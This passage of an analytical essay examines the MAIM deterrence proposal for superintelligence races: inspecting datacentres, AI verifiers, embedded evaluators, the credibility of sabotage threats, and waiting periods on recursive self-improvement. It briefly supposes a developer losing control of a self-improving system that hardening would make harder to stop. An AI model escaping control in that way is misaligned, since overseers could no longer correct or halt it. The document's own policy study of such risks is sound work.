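Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they think critics wrongly blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. States would be tempted to attack on bad evidence even if no one had proposed a deterrence regime. This is a good defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that a recursion line would work. A state that can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line can't reliably punish crossings or spare rivals that comply, and a rival that expects sabotage either way has less reason to hold back.

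### Inspection that protects secrets

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will secure inspections of datacentres. They cite as a precedent the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Datacentre inspections would similarly reduce false alarms by distinguishing projects that threaten the balance of power from those that merely run consumer services.

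A datacentre is harder to inspect than a missile site because inspectors must find out what its chips are computing. An expert who looked closely enough to rule out a recursion would probably learn valuable secrets. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes using an AI verifier instead. It would examine code and commands on site, check them against limits the inspected state had agreed to, and send out only a short report or a verdict on compliance. The inspecting state might learn only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models.

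Hendrycks and his co-authors call this idea "speculative but increasingly plausible", and Hendrycks and Khoja describe later verification work as promising but at an early stage. Both states would have to trust the verifier, so each would want proof that the other had not tampered with it. The verifier could examine only the machines it had access to. Someone would also have to turn "no recursion" into a test that software could apply, which again raises the problem of defining full autonomy. Simpler tools such as location checks on chips are more realistic in the near term, but they show only where a chip is, not what it is doing.

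Delaney thinks verification will largely determine whether a standoff could last for years or decades. Without it, each side would face pressure to break out first in secret. He adds that both sides would have an interest in developing verification once the standoff existed.

### The charge of circularity

Abecassis doubts that states could get that far. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but if a state cannot monitor the line without inspections, its threat is not credible and its rival has no reason to agree to them. He calls this circular and suggests that states could escape it by threatening targets they can identify without inspections, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He thinks this appears to be unprecedented and is close to blackmail, and he warns that states would have to scrutinise any transparency they obtained this way.

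Hendrycks and Khoja answer that espionage comes first. Intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax". Deterrence can therefore start with what each state can learn and do alone, then develop into a system of international verification. They add that a rival would confirm its belligerent intentions if it hardened its project and ignored demands for transparency despite escalating pressure.

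This does break the logical circle, since the first threats need only as much evidence as spies can supply. But espionage still has to be good enough to catch the first serious recursion, and laboratories have good reason to improve their security before then. Refusing inspection is also weaker evidence of a recursion than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. A state might refuse simply because it doesn't want foreigners near its most valuable industry, so treating refusal as proof would produce more of the false alarms that inspections are supposed to prevent.

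### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, outsiders gained a close view of frontier AI research, though not on behalf of any rival state. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. METR publishes its risk assessments, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November one, and it redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions. The company had recently signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations, including METR. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

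These evaluators are much better placed than a foreign spy to notice that people have stopped directing the research. But their findings reach Beijing only through public reports, after the company has removed what it considers sensitive. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The Chinese government would want much of the same information to judge whether Anthropic had begun a recursion. Each month's delay also adds nine months to the lead at the tenfold speedup in the illustration above.

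Even with access, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. An international inspector would face the same ambiguity with less goodwill from the company, and a government might decide whether to commit sabotage based on the inspector's answer. METR's arrangements with companies offer a partial model for handling secrets, because METR has the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information. Such a notice could tell a rival government that the public evidence was incomplete. To use the arrangement for a red line, however, that government would need evaluators it trusted, access to laboratories in both countries, and a duty to report a crossing within days.

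## Making the threat deter

Deterrence works only if a rival believes the threat before it starts an intelligence recursion. Once the recursion has started, deterrence has failed and only sabotage is left, even if the government learns within days that the red line has been crossed. Four of the seven conditions for deterrence concern this threat. The rival must believe that the government can carry it out and is willing to, the harm must outweigh the gain from a recursion, and the rival's leaders must weigh that harm against the gain when they decide.

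### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial works by convincing a state that the forbidden act will fail, while deterrence by punishment works by convincing it that the penalty will outweigh the gain even if the act succeeds. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis gives arming an ally as an example of denial, because it makes an invasion less likely to succeed, and the threat of economic sanctions as an example of punishment.

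MAIM relies mainly on denial, because most rungs of the escalation ladder target the AI project itself. Only the top rung, which threatens assets unrelated to AI, is punishment. Abecassis, citing Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, says that credible denial is often more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But the threat of denial may be too weak to deter unless it makes the project almost certain to fail.

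### How much a delay is worth

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can offer that guarantee. Developers who lose work can resume from an earlier version of a model. An attack on hardware probably won't reach all of it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises about an AI race, he has often seen the United States and China covertly sabotage each other while both projects continue more slowly. He has not yet seen even physical attacks stop AI development in these exercises, though he concedes that the sample is limited. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, is not confident that sabotage would cause even months of delay, and doubts that a few months would help much.

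If limited attacks on AI projects would do little to stop them, the deterring state has to make up for it by threatening punishment, through attacks on unrelated assets or general hostilities. A policy that began with limited attacks would then depend on the threat of war.

A delay can be enough, however, because the rival fears dominance, and dominance requires a lead. If one state is three months ahead and sabotage stops its project for six, the other overtakes it. Delay is much less useful once a recursion has been running for a while. In the earlier illustration, six months at a tenfold speedup produced a lead of 57 months, so a rival working at the ordinary pace would have to halt the leader's project for nearly five years to catch up. The rival therefore has to sabotage the project early, and again whenever the leader recovers. The stalemate in the tabletop exercises is closer to what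 MAIM aims for than Abecassis allows, since neither side pulls ahead. But it takes constant attacks to maintain, and the threat of those attacks has not deterred either side.

### Why a state might carry on anyway

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the American research organisation RAND, that halting development would leave a threatened state essentially as badly off as an attack would, because it loses its programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage. On this reasoning, the state might as well continue development and hope that no attack comes.

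Simple algebra shows how strong this objection is. Let *V* be the value of reaching superintelligence first, *p* the chance that sabotage stops the project, and *C* any further harm the state suffers if it is stopped. A state that carries on can expect (1 − *p*)*V* − *pC*, while one that gives up its programme gets nothing. If there is no further harm, carrying on is the better choice unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works 80% of the time, *C* must exceed a quarter of *V* to deter the state. At 50%, *C* must exceed all of *V*, which is a great deal if the state expects lasting dominance over every other state.

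Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats tied to recursion would steer even a determined racer towards less risky methods, and that the racer would use up resources protecting its project.

The point about safer methods is the better of the two, and it can be made more strongly. The RAND objection assumes that a state which obeys loses its whole programme, but a red line on recursion would still permit AI-assisted research. To illustrate with invented values, suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state and the slower, permitted path is worth 30. If sabotage works 80% of the time, racing is worth only 20, so the state should take the slower path even without further punishment. If sabotage works 60% of the time, racing is worth 40, and successful sabotage would have to bring further harm of about 17 to make the slower path better. This is why a narrow line needs a smaller threat than a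 ban on advanced AI would.

The slower path has to keep its value, though, and it is worth little to a state that thinks its rival is secretly running a recursion or that expects sabotage even if it complies. Abecassis also points out that leaders who see subjugation as the alternative to winning may accept very poor odds, though he grants that risk-averse leaders could refuse a gamble that looks favourable. Slowing a determined racer would still be useful, but it would no longer be deterrence.

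Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to sabotage it is self-defence. This is persuasive when a state is plainly making such a bid, but less so when a company is competing for customers and a foreign intelligence agency has misread its work. Using the threat to obtain inspections is also coercion, even if the inspections are a good idea.

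### Attribution and retaliation

Nuclear deterrence assumes that a victim will know who attacked it and be able to hit back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that neither assumption holds for AI, where attackers are hard to identify and retaliation might not succeed. They also doubt that either the United States or China could pull far ahead, partly because China can steal American models. A defender of MAIM responded in the comments that such theft is arguably a maiming attack itself, since it narrows the gap. That would make denial easier than it looks, but it would not help with loss of control, because two states would then have the dangerous system.

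Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection is based on the standards of retaliatory deterrence. MAIM is preemption, so it doesn't depend on retaliation. It also doesn't need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter even if no one could trace the sabotage.

This reply works for denial, because sabotage can disable a project even if nobody knows who did it. Attribution matters again when states use sabotage to send a message, as they are supposed to on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. A government that mistakes sabotage for an equipment fault has no reason to back down, and one that recognizes the sabotage may blame the wrong country. The saboteur therefore can't stay hidden if it wants its message understood.

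A state that maims a rival's AI project has good reason to stay hidden, because the rival can deter such an attack by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat as their main example of ambiguous deterrence that works. If it works, it should also discourage China from a serious attack on American AI infrastructure. Minor sabotage might stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation, but it is also the most likely to cause only a short delay. This objection still applies if MAIM is called preemption, because a preemptive attack can be deterred too.

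### If only missiles remain

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence. They oppose racing and think deterrence deserves further study because it could buy time for safety research. But they are unsure that states should pursue it, because the milder forms of sabotage may stop working. Frontier projects could use large numbers of AIs to fix their software flaws, and could improve their physical security and surveillance. Deterrence would then depend on missiles. A state might fire on a rival's datacentre because it wrongly suspected that an advanced system was being trained there, and risk nuclear escalation. This could happen even if only some states lost their milder options.

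Companies already have to harden their systems against criminals as well as foreign governments. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Better AI should also make flaws easier to find and fix. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid any hardening that could look like a drastic escalation, and they argue that it would take time and effort away from competing. That burden now does less to discourage hardening, so it is a weaker safeguard for MAIM than it was in 2025.

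Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge datacentres. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, since they want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger of war on the race itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing raises the risk of nuclear escalation but decline to say whether racing or deterrence is worse. MAIM could still add to the danger, for example if preparations for sabotage convinced a rival that an attack was coming.

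In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it. Each side would also be watching the other for the critical moment, and he and his RAND colleagues fear this would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He proposes that both states promise not to attack each other's AI, keep pace with each other, and hide, disperse and harden their systems. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, which they think would avoid disrupting American progress.

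This reverses MAIM's advice to leave AI projects vulnerable. Enforcing a red line on recursion would probably require hitting fewer than hundreds of targets, since a saboteur would only need to reach the sites where the recursion was running. Mazarr's plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment offers absolute dominance. A recursion at ten times the ordinary pace would make that less likely. If a developer lost control of its system, the dispersal and hardening meant to protect the project from attack would also make the system harder for anyone else to stop.

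### A one-in-four estimate

Delaney assigns a probability to each step of the argument, with the United States in the lead and China making the threat. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it attacks and delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25).

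Delaney describes the result as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. Strictly, the first two steps already include such a delay, and together they give 42%. The third step lowers the figure to 25% by also requiring the United States to yield. The table shows how the overall figure changes if one estimate changes and the other two stay the same.

| Step | Delaney's figure | Overall if 20 points lower | Overall if 20 points higher | Overall if certain |
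|---|---|---|---|---|
| China expects disempowerment | 70% | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| China attacks and causes the delay | 60% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| The United States backs down | 60% | 17% | 34% | 42% |

Even if one step were certain, the total would still be below half. The figures would also rise and fall together because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. If the third figure fell to 40% and the second fell to 40% as a result, the total would be 11%.

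Each figure reflects considerations on both sides. China will watch American AI closely, but even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Governments go to great lengths to protect their sovereignty, but missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than achieving dominance. But Washington might take a Chinese threat for a bluff, since many of Beijing's past "final warnings" led to little action.

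The estimate is a poor measure of deterrence in one respect. Its second step requires an attack, so it excludes the case where deterrence works perfectly because Washington believes the threat and never races. Delaney does observe that the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to be attacked and then to yield. The chance that MAIM restrains the United States may therefore be higher than 25%.

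But Mowshowitz thinks the threat can produce restraint without an attack only if every major player is confident that another takes superintelligence seriously, that it will try to stop them, and that the attempt will either succeed or escalate to total war. He worries that the threat could be real but not believed, in which case it would lead to an attack without deterring anything. He points out that North Korea gambled correctly that no one would go far enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons.

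### Restraint by law or agreement

In 2026 many people inside the AI companies began asking for limits that don't depend on sabotage. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published that July, has 1,171 signatories from frontier companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

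In September, Dario Amodei, who also signed, proposed putting evaluators inside companies, then coordinating among democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In November, he outlined legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). One such limit is a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The Straits Times reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days.

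A waiting period would be easier to check than full autonomy, because an evaluator inside the company could look up when staff first used a model for research. It would slow a recursion but not forbid one. Häggström's critical post *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off. On that assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days per generation would total 12 to 18 months. The wait Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, is 14 days, which would total 84 days over six generations.

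Anthropic adopted a wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended. The Straits Times described this as a sign of the pressure to keep pace with competitors and satisfy investors, though Amodei has said the wait may grow. The short wait is consistent with Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that wary rivals are unlikely to accept voluntary halts unless something can detect violations and keep violators from benefiting.

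A red line on intelligence recursion could be enforced without sabotage. American courts could enforce a waiting period on American companies without any threat from abroad. But the law would not bind China, and Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. For agreements between states, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a baseline. They also argue that racing is so dangerous, even for the likely winner, that a state may gain no more by racing alone than by joining in mutual restraint. If leaders came to agree, a modest penalty would be enough to deter them from racing.

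If leaders value dominance as highly as MAIM supposes, sanctions will seem minor by comparison, and Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an agreement needs a stronger threat behind it. An agreement would still make that threat more credible and easier to comply with, because both sides would know the rule and a state that followed it could expect its rival to be going slowly too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own in exchange for an American slowdown. The 2026 proposals therefore reduce the need for the threat, but they replace it only if states come to fear a recursion more than they want to win one.

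### Where governments stand

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly adopted recursion as a red line. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had asked for something close to this in a TIME opinion article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, arguing that for MAIM to work, the United States must make clear its position on rivals' destabilising AI projects.

The US government has since emphasised self-regulation by American companies. At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord covers audits, internal controls and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.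 Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it is voluntary and not legally binding.

The Chinese government doesn't seem to be preparing to draw such a line either. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Either could use it to warn the other about a recursion, but it would first have to decide what it was warning against. One of them may already have decided this in private, but it would have to tell the other for the line to deter.
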